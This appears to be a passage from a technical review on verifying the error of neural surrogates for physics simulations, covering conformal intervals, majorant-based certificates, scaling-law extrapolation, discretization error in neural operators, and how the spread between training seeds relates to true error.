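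### Conformal intervals

Split conformal prediction is an alternative that takes less computation and needs no equations. The engineer sets aside some examples with known answers, measures the trained model's error on each, and uses one of the largest errors as the half-width of an interval around every new prediction. With 20 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the standard rule takes the 19th smallest error. If the new case comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 21 errors, so it has at least a 19/21 (90.5%) chance of being no larger than the 19th smallest calibration error.

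This guarantee is called marginal coverage because it holds on average over random draws of the calibration examples and the new case, not for each input separately. If one input in ten is difficult, intervals that fail on every difficult input and succeed on all the others still cover 90% of cases.

Dovelos calibrated 90% intervals for the two reduced-basis networks with 20 and 24 examples. Inside the training range, the intervals contained the true impedance in 17 of 18 tests and were about as narrow as the certified intervals. Outside that range, they contained it in none of 14 tests. The errors were at least nine times the calibrated half-width, so the ranking argument no longer applied. Conformal prediction does not guarantee coverage in this situation, but the engineer could not have detected the failure from the intervals alone.

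### Functional majorants

An exactly conserved current can be hard to construct. Functional majorants, which Sergey Repin developed, allow any current $y$ that doesn't cross the insulation and add a penalty for the charge it fails to conserve:

$$\|\sigma\nabla(v-u)\|\le\|\sigma\nabla v-y\|+\frac{C_F}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}}\,\|\nabla\cdot y\|_{L^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the lowest conductivity and $C_F$ is a constant that depends on the domain. If $y$ conserves charge exactly, the second term vanishes and the hypercircle bound remains. Pauly and Repin (2011), in *Functional A Posteriori Error Estimates for Elliptic Problems in Exterior Domains*, stress that such bounds apply to any approximation with finite energy, whatever method produced it.

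In *Astral* (2024), Fanaskov, Yu and colleagues trained networks to minimize a majorant, with $y$ as an extra output. This can catch errors between collocation points that the residual at those points doesn't reveal. For $u''=0$ with $u=0$ at both ends of an interval, a tent-shaped function has zero residual everywhere except at its peak, but the majorant uses its slope, which is wrong everywhere. Across 100 diffusion problems, the local energy error had an average correlation of 0.22 with the local size of the residual and 0.82 with the majorant's local values.

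The error bounds of Fanaskov and colleagues were on average about twice the actual error for a convection–diffusion equation and about eleven times the error for one form of Maxwell's equations. However, Fanaskov and colleagues estimate the integrals in the bounds from sampled points, and they warn that if a network overfits to those points, the computed bound can be smaller than the actual error.

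The bound also depends heavily on the choice of $y$. Dovelos averaged the current between neighbouring cells, which takes the least computation. The penalty then reached 3,100 for a field of size 0.10, even for the solver's own accurate solution, and almost all of it came from two cells at the junction between electrode and shaft. A trained or optimized current would do better, so this result isn't evidence against the method of Fanaskov and colleagues.

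### Obstacle problems

*Certified neural approximations for parabolic obstacle problems* (Damircheli, 2026) extends majorants to time-dependent problems with a one-sided constraint, such as melting ice, a membrane pressed against a rigid object, and the pricing of options that the holder can exercise early. The network predicts the solution, its flux and the contact force. Wherever the predicted solution passes through the obstacle, the method replaces it with the obstacle. The method needs access to the network's layers because it works out guaranteed lower and upper limits for each layer in turn and uses them to bound the integrals.

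On a one-dimensional melting problem, the certified flux error was at most 26.3% of the size of the solution's flux, only about 1.3 times the estimated actual error. On a two-dimensional problem with an expanding disk, the certified flux errors were between 28% and 34%, but each network took more than four and a half hours to check.

On a one-dimensional problem with a rising obstacle and no known formula for the solution, training reduced the loss by a factor of about 360, but the certified error bounds were still larger than the solution itself. A later comparison with a conventional solver confirmed that the networks' errors were that large, at about 125% in the flux. Their predicted contact force had fallen to almost zero, so they had learned to solve the equation without the obstacle. Training took nearly four minutes and certification about fourteen, while the conventional solver needed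 about two seconds.

### What a useful certificate requires

The engineer has to know the equations to compute an error bound from a single output. A checker will certify a correct solution to a wrong specification, so it will not detect a mistake in the conductivity. A surrogate trained only on experiments has no equations to check against, but conformal intervals are still possible if calibration measurements are available.

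The hypercircle theorem for conduction also requires a linear, steady problem whose solution minimizes an energy. Similar bounds exist for some nonlinear problems, such as conduction where the conductivity rises with the field, because the energy is still convex, with a single minimum. *A posteriori error estimation for coarse or distorted meshes* (2026) credits Bartels and Kaltenbach with extending the approach to general convex minimization problems. The Navier–Stokes equations don't minimize a convex energy, so these bounds don't apply to turbulence.

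Finally, the output must be accurate in energy, which for conduction means accurate gradients on a grid fine enough to resolve them. Most surrogates are trained and tested on values at points rather than gradients. An engineer who wants certificates should therefore choose an architecture that restricts the output to physically plausible fields, as the reduced-basis networks do, and test the output's gradients before relying on it.

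## Whether growing the network and the data can replace refining a grid

A surrogate trained only on data has no equations from which to compute a residual or a certificate, but an engineer can still retrain it with more neurons or more examples and see how the results change. The proposal is to treat these runs like a grid study by training at several network sizes and data amounts, fitting a power law, and extrapolating to an unlimited network with unlimited data.

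### The scaling law and the grid expansion

Let $n$ be the number of parameters and $N$ the number of training examples. A common fit for the average test error is

$$E(n,N)\approx A\,n^{-\alpha}+B\,N^{-\beta}+E_0,$$

where the engineer has to fit all five constants. $E_0$ is the floor, the error that remains however large $n$ and $N$ become. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, use a version of this law for neural operators. Their first term covers the grid spacing and the limits of the architecture, the second covers sampling error, and the floor is what imperfect training leaves behind. They call the formula a heuristic. The grid expansion, $f_h=f_{\text{exact}}+g\,h^p+\dots$, has a proof behind it when the solution is smooth.

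In a grid study, the engineer also knows what order of convergence to expect. If a second-order scheme has an observed order of 1.2, something is wrong. According to Jakeman and colleagues, neural networks have no known convergence rates outside special classes of problems, so there is usually no expected value to compare with a fitted $\alpha$ or $\beta$.

Grid refinement has a single parameter, $h$, at least when the time step shrinks along with the cells. Scaling a learned model involves the network's width, its depth and the amount of training data $n$, and there is no general rule for how width and depth should grow with $n$. An engineer who adds only data will see the error follow $A\,n^{-\alpha}+E_0$ and flatten at $E_0$, and may mistake this for convergence.

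The asymptotic range is also harder to recognize, because a larger network can have a larger error. *The Cost-Accuracy Trade-Off In Operator Learning With Neural Networks* (de Hoop, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compared four architectures. On a structural mechanics problem, three of them overfitted at every amount of training data tried, so their test error rose as the networks grew.

As the network and the data grow, a surrogate can at best approach the simulation that supplied its data, not the exact solution. Huang and Stuart trained a network to predict the pressure on the surface of a car, with an error of 12.0% on its finest set of surface points. They also ran a conventional flow solver on six cars, using meshes of about 22 million cells. Stopping after 2,000 iterations instead of 7,000 changed the surface pressure by 12.1%. When reference solutions still change this much with further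 iterations, even a network that fit them perfectly would have an unknown numerical error.

The scaling law, like a test-set score, describes only an average error. To estimate the error of a single prediction, the engineer would have to extrapolate the predictions themselves, and a regular fall in the size of the error isn't enough to make that possible. Suppose the exact value is 1.000 and three networks of increasing size predict 1.08, 1.04 and 0.98. The error halves in size each time, but the three-grid formula gives an order of −0.58 and a limit of 1.16. The formula works only if the errors keep the same sign as they shrink. This holds for a grid scheme in the asymptotic range but isn't guaranteed for separately trained networks.

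### What training noise does to the extrapolation

The three grid solutions from the earlier example, 1.080, 1.040 and 1.020, gave an order of 1 and a limit of 1.000. Suppose the same numbers came from three networks, each twice the size of the last, and that an unlucky seed could shift the largest network's answer by 0.010 in either direction.

| Finest value | Observed order | Limit | Estimated error | Actual error |
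|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.030 | 2.00 | 1.027 | 0.003 | 0.030 |
| 1.020 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1.010 | 0.42 | 0.920 | 0.090 | 0.010 |

The error estimate is smallest for the least accurate answer and largest for the most accurate one. In the first row, the GCI would be about 0.004, so the band around 1.030 would miss the true value by a wide margin, even though the observed order of exactly 2 would look reassuring.

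For small shifts, the limit moves by four times any change in the finest value, by four times any change in the middle value in the opposite direction, and by the same amount as any change in the coarsest. If each network's answer has an independent standard deviation of 0.010 between seeds, the standard deviation of the limit is therefore roughly

$$\sqrt{4^2+4^2+1^2}\times0.010\approx0.057,$$

almost three times the error of 0.020 that the engineer wants to estimate.

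Averaging the answers of $m$ seeds at each size divides this by $\sqrt m$. Reducing it to 0.005 takes about 130 seeds per size, or about 400 training runs in total. If the order is known in advance to be $p=1$, the limit is twice the finest value minus the middle one, and 20 seeds at each of two sizes are enough. Spacing the sizes by a factor of four instead of two also reduces the requirement, to about 16 seeds at each of three sizes. But then the largest network has to be sixteen times the size of the smallest, and the same power law has to hold over that whole range.

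The computation required also rises with accuracy. At first order, each doubling of the network halves the differences the engineer is trying to measure, so if the seed spread stays the same, the next level needs four times as many seeds, each used to train a larger network. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the seeds share. If too little data makes every network's prediction 0.020 too high, the average of a thousand networks will also be 0.020 too high.

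### Measured exponents and floors

de Hoop and colleagues studied four maps from one function to another, with up to hundreds of thousands of parameters in their Fourier neural operators. They fitted the test error of these operators to a power of the cost of one evaluation, with 10,000 training examples for each problem. The last column below follows from their exponents.

| Problem | Exponent | Extra cost to halve the error |
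|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes flow: forcing to solution | 1.129 | 1.8 times |
| Helmholtz equation: wave speed to wave field | 0.725 | 2.6 times |
| Structural mechanics: load to stress | 0.093 | about 1,800 times |
| Advection: initial to later profile | 0.0025 | about 10¹²⁰ times |

The exponents differ by a factor of 450 between problems for the same architecture. De Hoop and colleagues presume that the smoothness of the outputs explains this, since the stress field jumps at a material interface and the advected profiles consist of steps. The advection result means that larger networks didn't help.

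Jakeman and colleagues found the same division between problems when they added data. On the two smooth problems, the error of all but the smallest networks fell roughly as $N^{-1/2}$, the rate at which an average of random samples converges. On the other two, it generally fell more slowly and then levelled out at every network size. They recommend running and reporting such tests even without a theory behind them. If the error is still falling at the $N^{-1/2}$ rate, more data is worth collecting, and if it has flattened, the model probably needs to change.

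However, an average error can hide a large error on the input that matters. On the Helmholtz problem, all four architectures did worst on the same test input, which was close to resonance. When de Hoop and colleagues tested two of the problems on inputs about twice as large as those in training, the error fell more slowly with added data than it did on ordinary test inputs, so an exponent fitted to the ordinary test set would have overstated how quickly the error falls on the larger inputs.

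Huang and Stuart's results for flow through porous material show how much depends on the choice of curve. Their neural operator maps the permeability of the material to the pressure. With a fixed architecture, its relative error fell as follows:

| Training examples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.00918 | 0.00682 | 0.00556 | 0.00491 |

Huang and Stuart fit a decay of $N^{-0.30}$ with no floor, but the slope drops from 0.43 between the first two points to 0.18 between the last two. The three-grid formula, which allows for a floor, gives an exponent of 0.91 and a floor of 0.0041 for the first three errors, and 0.95 and 0.0042 for the last three. The agreement between these two estimates favours the curve with a floor, and Huang and Stuart themselves describe a plateau near 0.005.

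The curve without a floor would reach an error of 0.001 at about 1.6 million examples, while the curve with a floor would never reach it. The floor is sensitive to noise. Raising the last error by 2% moves the floor to 0.0046, and lowering it by 2% moves the floor to 0.0037.

Growing the network reduced the error less regularly. With 8,000 examples, four networks of increasing size had errors of 0.01137, 0.00546, 0.00491 and 0.00470. Extrapolating from the first three gives a limit of 0.00485, but the fourth network's error was below that limit. The fourth network had about 18 times as many Fourier weights as the third, and its error was only 4% lower.

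If the three terms of the scaling law add, then by these fits limited data accounts for roughly 0.0007 of the third network's error of 0.0049, and limited size for roughly 0.0003. That leaves about 0.0039 from other sources. Huang and Stuart suspect the fixed resolution of 128 × 128 points or the optimizer.

Their conventional solver had no such plateau on the grids they used to fit its convergence. Its error fell roughly as the 1.1th power of the grid spacing, rather than the second power expected for smooth problems, because the permeability jumps between two values. At low to moderate accuracy, the neural operator was still about ten times faster on a graphics processor. An engineer who needs 1% accuracy may sensibly prefer the neural operator, but can't reach 0.01% by following the fitted curve.

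### A network inside a convergent method

The clearest measurement of an error floor comes from a network that replaces only one step of a conventional method. Mesh-free methods compute derivatives from values at scattered points. At each point, a high-order mesh-free method solves a small linear system to weight the neighbouring points. In *Exploring Neural Network Surrogates for High-Order Mesh-Free Interpolants*, Starepravo, Fourtakas and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the solution of that system for a second-order method, using about 1.3 million neighbourhoods. They then differentiated a known function on finer and finer sets of points.

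For the first derivative, the network matched the conventional method's second-order convergence down to a spacing of 0.01. At finer spacings, its error stayed at about 10⁻⁴. For the Laplacian, a sum of second derivatives, the network stopped matching the conventional method at a coarser spacing, where its error was about 10⁻³, and further refinement made the result worse.

A short calculation explains both results. Suppose the network's errors change the weights by a small relative amount $\delta$. For a first derivative, the total error is then about $Ch^2+\delta$. With $C=1$ and $\delta=10^{-4}$, the two terms are equal at $h=0.01$, which is where the curve flattened. The weights for the Laplacian are proportional to $1/h^2$, so the same relative error adds an error of about $\delta/h$, which grows as the points move closer together.

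Above the floor, most of the error comes from the grid, and an engineer can estimate it in the usual way. The engineer has to measure the floor separately, by testing on a known function. Starepravo and colleagues lowered the floor with a larger network, which kept converging at every spacing they tried, but it took longer than solving the linear systems directly. A smaller network was up to five times faster until it reached its floor.

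Their first network, which predicted the weights directly, without the intermediate linear system, did worse. It converged only for spacings between 0.5 and 0.1, although plots of its weights looked the same as plots of the correct ones.

Higher-order methods need even more accurate networks. Starepravo and colleagues added random errors of at most one part in ten million to the exact solutions of the linear systems and then computed the Laplacian. The second-order method converged at every spacing. The fourth-order method began to diverge at a spacing of 0.02 and the sixth-order method at 0.05, while the eighth-order method diverged at every spacing. All of their networks had much larger errors than the ones added in this test.

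### Operators with no power law

Better training might lower some of these floors. But *The Parametric Complexity of Operator Learning* (Lanthaler and Stuart, 2023) proves that error does not always fall as a power of network size, even with perfect training.

They start from a known result for functions of $D$ variables with $r$ derivatives. To approximate some of these functions with an error of $\epsilon$, a network with ReLU activations, which are piecewise linear, needs a size of at least $\epsilon^{-\gamma D/r}$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed positive constant. This is a power law, but its exponent grows with the number of variables. A neural operator's input function amounts to infinitely many variables, such as the amplitudes of all its Fourier waves. If the input is smooth, the amplitude of wave $j$ shrinks like $j^{-\alpha}$ (a different $\alpha$ from the one in the scaling law), so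 later waves matter less, but they never drop out altogether.

Lanthaler and Stuart combine hard functions of every dimension $D$ into a single smooth map. Roughly speaking, a network that approximates the map must then have a size of at least

$$\left(D^{\,r(1+\alpha)}\,\epsilon\right)^{-\gamma D/r}\quad\text{for every } D.$$

The strongest bound comes from choosing $D$ to suit the error. If $D$ makes the bracket equal to $1/e$, the required size is $e^{\gamma D/r}$, and $D$ itself is proportional to $\epsilon^{-1/((1+\alpha)r)}$. The size must therefore grow at least as fast as

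$$\exp\left(c\,\epsilon^{-1/((1+\alpha)r)}\right),$$

apart from an arbitrarily small change in the exponent. They call this the curse of parametric complexity.

Suppose $\alpha=2$ and $r=1$, the bound is exact, and a network needs a million parameters to reach a certain error. Halving that error takes about 36 million parameters, halving it again takes 3.3 billion, and halving it a third time takes a trillion. If the error is fitted as a power of network size, the exponent is $-0.19$ over the first halving, $-0.15$ over the second and $-0.12$ over the third. A power law fitted to smaller networks would therefore always predict a lower error for larger networks than they would reach.

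The bound is a worst case over all maps of a given smoothness, so it doesn't show that any particular equation in engineering is this hard. But it is fairly robust. Lanthaler and Stuart extend it to Fourier neural operators. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) shows that the curse remains when we measure the average error over inputs instead of the largest. *Multiple Neural Operators Achieve Near-Optimal Rates for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) finds bounds of the same exponential kind for training one network on many operators. The review *Operator Learning* (2024) lists two ways to avoid the curse: letting the weights change discontinuously with the target operator, or adapting the architecture to it.

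Using the structure of the equation can limit how large the network must be. For Hamilton–Jacobi equations, information travels along paths that follow an ordinary differential equation with a few variables. Lanthaler and Stuart designed a network that learns the motion along these paths and reconstructs the solution from their endpoints. They proved that, to reach an error of $\epsilon$, its size needs to grow only as a power of $1/\epsilon$. Kovachki and colleagues' favourable bounds for Fourier neural operators on Navier–Stokes flow also depend on the equation, because the network they construct imitates a numerical method. An engineer who fits a power law is therefore making an assumption about the equation that smoothness alone doesn't justify.

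### The grid inside a neural operator

A neural operator has a grid of its own. In theory, a Fourier neural operator transforms functions defined at every point of the domain, but a computer stores their values at finitely many points. The same trained weights work on a coarser or finer grid, so the engineer can refine the grid without retraining. Trautner, Lanthaler and Stuart (2024), in *Discretization Error of Fourier Neural Operators*, proved that the error from storing finitely many values falls as a power of the grid spacing, with an exponent that depends on how smooth the input is.

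This error comes from aliasing. On a grid of 16 points, a wave that oscillates 18 times across a periodic domain has exactly the same values as one that oscillates twice. If a layer's input contains a wave of frequency 9 and its activation squares the values, the output contains a wave of frequency 18. On the 16-point grid, the next layer receives it as frequency 2 and processes it with the wrong weights. On a 64-point grid, the two waves are distinct, so this error disappears.

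Refining the grid brings the output closer to what the trained operator would produce with infinitely many points, which is not the exact solution of the equation. Suppose the exact value of some quantity is 1.000, and the trained operator gives 1.066, 1.054 and 1.051 on three grids, each twice as fine as the last. The changes are 0.012 and 0.003, so the observed order is 2. The extrapolated value is 1.050 and the GCI is about 0.001. These results would pass as a very good grid study, yet the answer is off by 5%. The learned error is the same on every grid, so subtracting one solution from another cancels it.

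Refining the evaluation grid is still useful, because it shows whether that grid adds noticeably to the error. The results can also mislead, because training fits the weights to the training grid, including its aliasing. A neural operator can therefore become less accurate on a finer grid even as its discretization error shrinks. Some architectures avoid aliasing by design, which leaves only the learned error.

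### Learned models with known convergence rates

Some learned models allow a proper convergence study. Jakeman and colleagues name polynomial chaos expansions, Gaussian processes and some operator methods. In the first two, the fitting is mostly or entirely a linear problem with a single solution, and theory connects the error to something the engineer can refine.

A polynomial chaos expansion writes the output as a sum of polynomials in the uncertain inputs, chosen to suit the inputs' probability distribution. For example, the function $1/(2-z)$, for $z$ between −1 and 1, can be expanded in Chebyshev polynomials, which suit inputs clustered near the ends of the interval. At $z=1$, where the exact value is 1, the expansions of degree 2, 4 and 6 give 0.96966, 0.99782 and 0.99984. The second change is about 13.9 times smaller than the first. This matches the theoretical factor, $(2+\sqrt3)^2$,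 which depends on the position of the point $z=2$, where the function becomes infinite. Extrapolating with the same factor gives 1.00000.

The error here falls by a constant factor with each added degree, which is faster than any power law. Repeating the fit on the same data gives the same coefficients apart from round-off, so there is no seed noise to average out. The engineer still needs enough simulation runs to determine the coefficients accurately, and a jump or kink in the function destroys the fast rate. High dimensions are also a problem, since with 20 inputs an expansion has 10,626 coefficients at degree 4 and about 3.1 million at degree 8.

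A Gaussian process predicts the output for a new input from that input's similarity to the training inputs, as defined by a function called the kernel. Once the kernel is fixed, the prediction also comes from a linear system. The counterpart of the grid spacing is the fill distance $h$, the largest distance from any possible input to the nearest training input. If the examples are free of noise and the target is smooth enough, the largest error for the widely used Matérn kernels falls at least as fast as $h^\nu$, where $\nu$ is a smoothness setting of the kernel. With $d$ input variables, halving the fill distance takes about $2^d$ times as many examples, so reducing the error this way is practical only when $d$ is small.

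The process also gives a standard deviation at each input. Under the same conditions, the error is at most that standard deviation times a norm of the target function. The norm is usually unknown, so the standard deviation alone is not a guaranteed bound. Most users also tune the kernel to the data, and this tuning can have several local optima. A convergence study is cleaner if the engineer keeps the kernel fixed while adding examples.

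Rates also exist for the linear components of neural operators. *Controlling Statistical, Discretization, and Truncation Errors in Learning Fourier Linear Operators* (2024) proves separate bounds on the three errors in its title for the linear core of a Fourier layer. It also cites 2023 work on elliptic equations, such as those for steady heat conduction, in which actively choosing the training inputs made the error fall exponentially with the number of examples. The paper leaves complete networks with several nonlinear layers to future work.

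Random-feature least squares comes closest to an ordinary neural network. It draws the weights of a hidden layer at random, keeps them fixed, and fits only the output weights, so training is again a linear problem with no local minima. For suitable target functions, the error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons. But the random draw makes the answer vary from run to run, and at this rate of convergence the variation can be as large as the error. When it is, the results show no steady trend that three-grid extrapolation could use, and the engineer has to average over many draws or compare them with each other.

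## What the spread between training seeds measures

Seed noise can ruin an extrapolation over network sizes, but an engineer can measure it directly by training the same network several times with different seeds and comparing the answers. The standard deviation between the runs is the seed spread. An engineer can compute it for any learned model, because it requires no exact solution or governing equations. However, it measures only one part of the error, and the other part can be much larger.

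### What changes from run to run

Besides the initial weights and the order of the training examples, a seed can control dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and data augmentation, which randomly alters the examples, for instance by flipping images. In a PINN, it may also determine the collocation points.

Two runs with the same seed can still differ. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* lists several sources of noise, including the random order in which parallel threads on a graphics processor add up numbers. The order matters because the computer rounds after each addition. In single precision, starting from 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1.

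Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured these sources separately. For each source, they trained a 14-layer image classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, while holding the others fixed.

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Images on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
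| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Low-level arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

cuDNN, a library of routines for graphics processors, performs the low-level arithmetic. In one test, its randomness changed the output of a single operation by only 0.003%. An engineer can't control this randomness with a seed but can switch it off, which reduces speed by about 15%.

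For the last row, Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight by the smallest amount the computer can store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs, accuracy then differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the data and by more than 10 points after three. Training amplifies tiny differences much as a chaotic system does, so any source that changes the weights at all leads to about the same variation. In linear models, a one-bit change left all test predictions the same, but adding one hidden layer brought the variation back. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, replicated the one-bit result and found that it depends on how long training lasts.

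If the four sources acted independently, their variances would add and the combined standard deviation would be about 0.47 points instead of 0.26. An engineer who fixes the initial weights and varies only the data order will therefore still see nearly the full spread, and won't reduce it much by eliminating one source at a time.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, ranked the sources differently. They studied five tasks, from image recognition to peptide binding, with 200 seeds per source. Resampling the data caused the most variance in measured performance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the data order. Each resampling also changed the test examples, and they found that the limited size of the test set explained the variation well. The ranking therefore applies to scores.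 Changing only the seed seems to miss the largest source of variance in them, but the answer to one particular question may depend on the training data less than the ranking suggests.

### Shared error and spread

Let $f_s$ be the answer of the network trained with seed $s$, $\bar f$ the average answer over all possible seeds, and $u$ the exact value. Then

$$f_s-u=(\bar f-u)+(f_s-\bar f).$$

The first bracket is the shared error, which is the same for every run. The second is the deviation of this run from the average. When we square both sides and average over seeds, the cross term vanishes because the deviations average to zero:

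$$\text{mean of }(f_s-u)^2=(\bar f-u)^2+\sigma^2.$$

Comparing runs gives an estimate of the seed spread $\sigma$ but no information about the shared error $\bar f-u$. The shared error includes the effects of the architecture's limits, the one training set that all the runs use, any tendency of the optimizer to stop short in the same way each time, and the numerical error of the simulation that supplied the data.

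Suppose we train a surrogate on data from the fine-grid simulation in the first example, which gave 1.020 where the exact value was 1.000. Five seeds give predictions of 1.021, 1.018, 1.022, 1.019 and 1.020. Their standard deviation is 0.0016, but their average is off by 0.020, almost thirteen times as much, because all five networks have learned the simulation's discretization error.

The PINNs of Xu and colleagues similarly failed on the convection problem from all 2,000 random starting points. Every run used single precision, so changing the seed could not reveal that the number format was the problem.

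The formula implies that the root-mean-square error of a run is at least $\sigma$. Two runs give a lower limit without statistics. If their answers differ by 0.04, at least one is wrong by 0.02 or more. A large spread therefore proves that there is a large error. Solution verification needs to establish that the error is small, and a small spread doesn't prove that.

Many engineers use a deep ensemble, in which the average of several networks is the prediction and their spread is its uncertainty. Averaging reduces the random part of the error but not the shared part, as Summers and Dinneen's figures show. Their single networks had an accuracy of about 90.0%. Going from one network to two added 1.82 points, from two to four added 0.89, and from four to eight added 0.43, bringing accuracy to about 93.1%. Going from twenty to forty added only 0.08. Two separate ensembles of twenty disagreed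 on only 2.0% of the images, yet by these figures each misclassified between 6% and 7% of them.

### How many runs it takes

With few runs, even the spread is uncertain. Let $s$ now stand for the standard deviation calculated from $m$ runs. If the answers follow a normal distribution, $(m-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. This gives a 95% confidence interval for the true spread:

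$$s\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}}\;\le\;\sigma\;\le\;s\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}},$$

where the two $\chi^2$ values are the points below which 97.5% and 2.5% of the distribution lie.

| Runs | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 s | 6.28 s |
| 5 | 0.60 s | 2.87 s |
| 10 | 0.69 s | 1.83 s |
| 30 | 0.80 s | 1.34 s |
| 100 | 0.88 s | 1.16 s |

For the five surrogates above, the true spread could be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.0045. Three runs, a common number in papers, barely determine a spread's order of magnitude.

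The right interval also depends on its use. The 95% interval for the average over all seeds is $\pm\,2.78\,s/\sqrt5$, or 1.018 to 1.022. An engineer who deploys a single network needs the interval for the answer of one further run, which is wider, at about ±0.005, because it includes that run's own deviation. Neither interval contains the exact value of 1.000, and more runs would only narrow the first one around the wrong answer.

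### Runs that fail outright

A normal distribution describes the results poorly when some runs succeed and others fail. Suppose nine out of ten PINNs give answers close to 1.00 and the tenth collapses to the zero solution. The average is 0.90 and the standard deviation is about 0.32, but together they describe neither group. It is better to report the failure rate and the spread among the successful runs.

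The engineer should define failure before looking at the answers, because otherwise it is easy to discard the runs that look wrong. The criterion can be a limit on the final training loss for a PINN, or on the error on held-out examples for a surrogate. Judging runs by whether they agree with the majority is unsafe, because every run may have failed.

Rare failures are also hard to detect or rule out with only a few runs. If a tenth of all runs fail, five runs will include no failure 59% of the time. Even ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

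Jordan fine-tuned BERT-large, a language model with this kind of instability, 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases. Its accuracy can vary by more than 15 points between runs. Jordan estimates the standard deviation of its true accuracy at 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base. Training BERT-large several times and keeping the run that does best on validation data is therefore worthwhile, but with BERT-base this mostly selects runs that scored well by chance.

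### When disagreement matches the error

The best case for using the spread as an error estimate comes from classification. If two networks each misclassify a fraction $\epsilon$ of the images, the fraction on which they disagree can range from 0, if they make exactly the same mistakes, to $2\epsilon$, if they never err on the same image. In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal observed that two networks trained on separate data disagree at a rate close to $\epsilon$. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found nearly the same result for networks trained on the same data with different seeds. An engineer could then estimate the error rate from how often the networks disagree on new, unlabeled images.

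In one experiment, networks trained on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from different initial weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the test images. When the networks were trained on separate data, the error was 34.1% and the disagreement 35.4%. Changing only the seed thus produced most of the disagreement that separate training data produced, but this disagreement slightly underestimated the error.

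Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. The collection of all runs is calibrated if, for example, among the images that 80% of the runs label "cat", 80% really are cats. Take a problem with two classes and consider the images that a fraction $q$ of the runs put in class A. Two random runs disagree on such an image with probability

$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q).$$

If the runs are calibrated, a fraction $q$ of these images belong to class A, and a random run gets each of them wrong with probability $1-q$. The other $1-q$ belong to class B, and a run gets those wrong with probability $q$. The error rate is therefore $2q(1-q)$, the same as the rate at which two runs disagree. For $q=0.8$, both rates are 32%. Since the two rates are equal for every $q$, they are equal over the whole set of images.

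Calibration requires the runs to be right on every image where they all agree, that is, where $q$ is 0 or 1. The condition therefore excludes by assumption the case an engineer should worry about most, in which all the seeds agree and are wrong.

The decomposition into shared error and spread leads to the same conclusion. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) shows that when each prediction is represented as a list with a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for every other class, the disagreement rate equals the variance between runs and the error rate equals half the mean squared error. The mean squared error is the squared shared error plus the variance, so the two rates are equal exactly when the squared shared error, averaged over the images, equals the variance. Calibration guarantees this equality, but the predictions alone can't confirm it.

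Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the method circular because checking calibration on new data requires the correct labels, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think calibration may be a safe assumption for data like the training data. Kirsch and Gal tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, even on ordinary test images. It was worse still on images from a different source. The error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement can help find the inputs on which a model is least reliable.

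The match also fails on some ordinary test sets. Summers and Dinneen didn't set out to test it, but their results allow a comparison:

| Test set | Error rate | Disagreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10.0% | 10.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.86% | 0.56% |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 28.1% | 20.7% |

Disagreement underestimates the error by about a quarter on ImageNet and about a third on the digits. *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) points out that the experiments in which disagreement matched error used networks with zero training error, and that it is harder to train a network to high confidence on ImageNet. That may explain the gap on ImageNet, but probably not the one on the digits, which networks normally fit almost perfectly.

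### Scores vary less than predictions

Papers usually report how much a test score varies between training seeds. Jordan trained a CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times and found an average accuracy of 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Most of this variation arose because the test set has only 10,000 images.

To see why, let $\varepsilon_i$ be the fraction of runs that misclassify image $i$. If a run's mistakes on different images are independent, the variance of its error rate over $n$ images is

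$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

For Jordan's networks, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Only the small excess reflects real differences in quality. Jordan estimates that on an unlimited supply of similar images, the networks' accuracies would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points. Consistent with this, the quarter of the runs that did best on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

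For two classes, calibration predicts that this noise gives the test score a variance of about $\epsilon/2n$, where $\epsilon$ is the average error rate and $n$ is the number of test images. Jordan checked this by dividing the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups in all 511 possible ways, and the formula fitted the results almost perfectly. With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 test images, the standard deviation is 0.16 points, so a difference of 0.1 points between two networks is no reason to prefer one of them.

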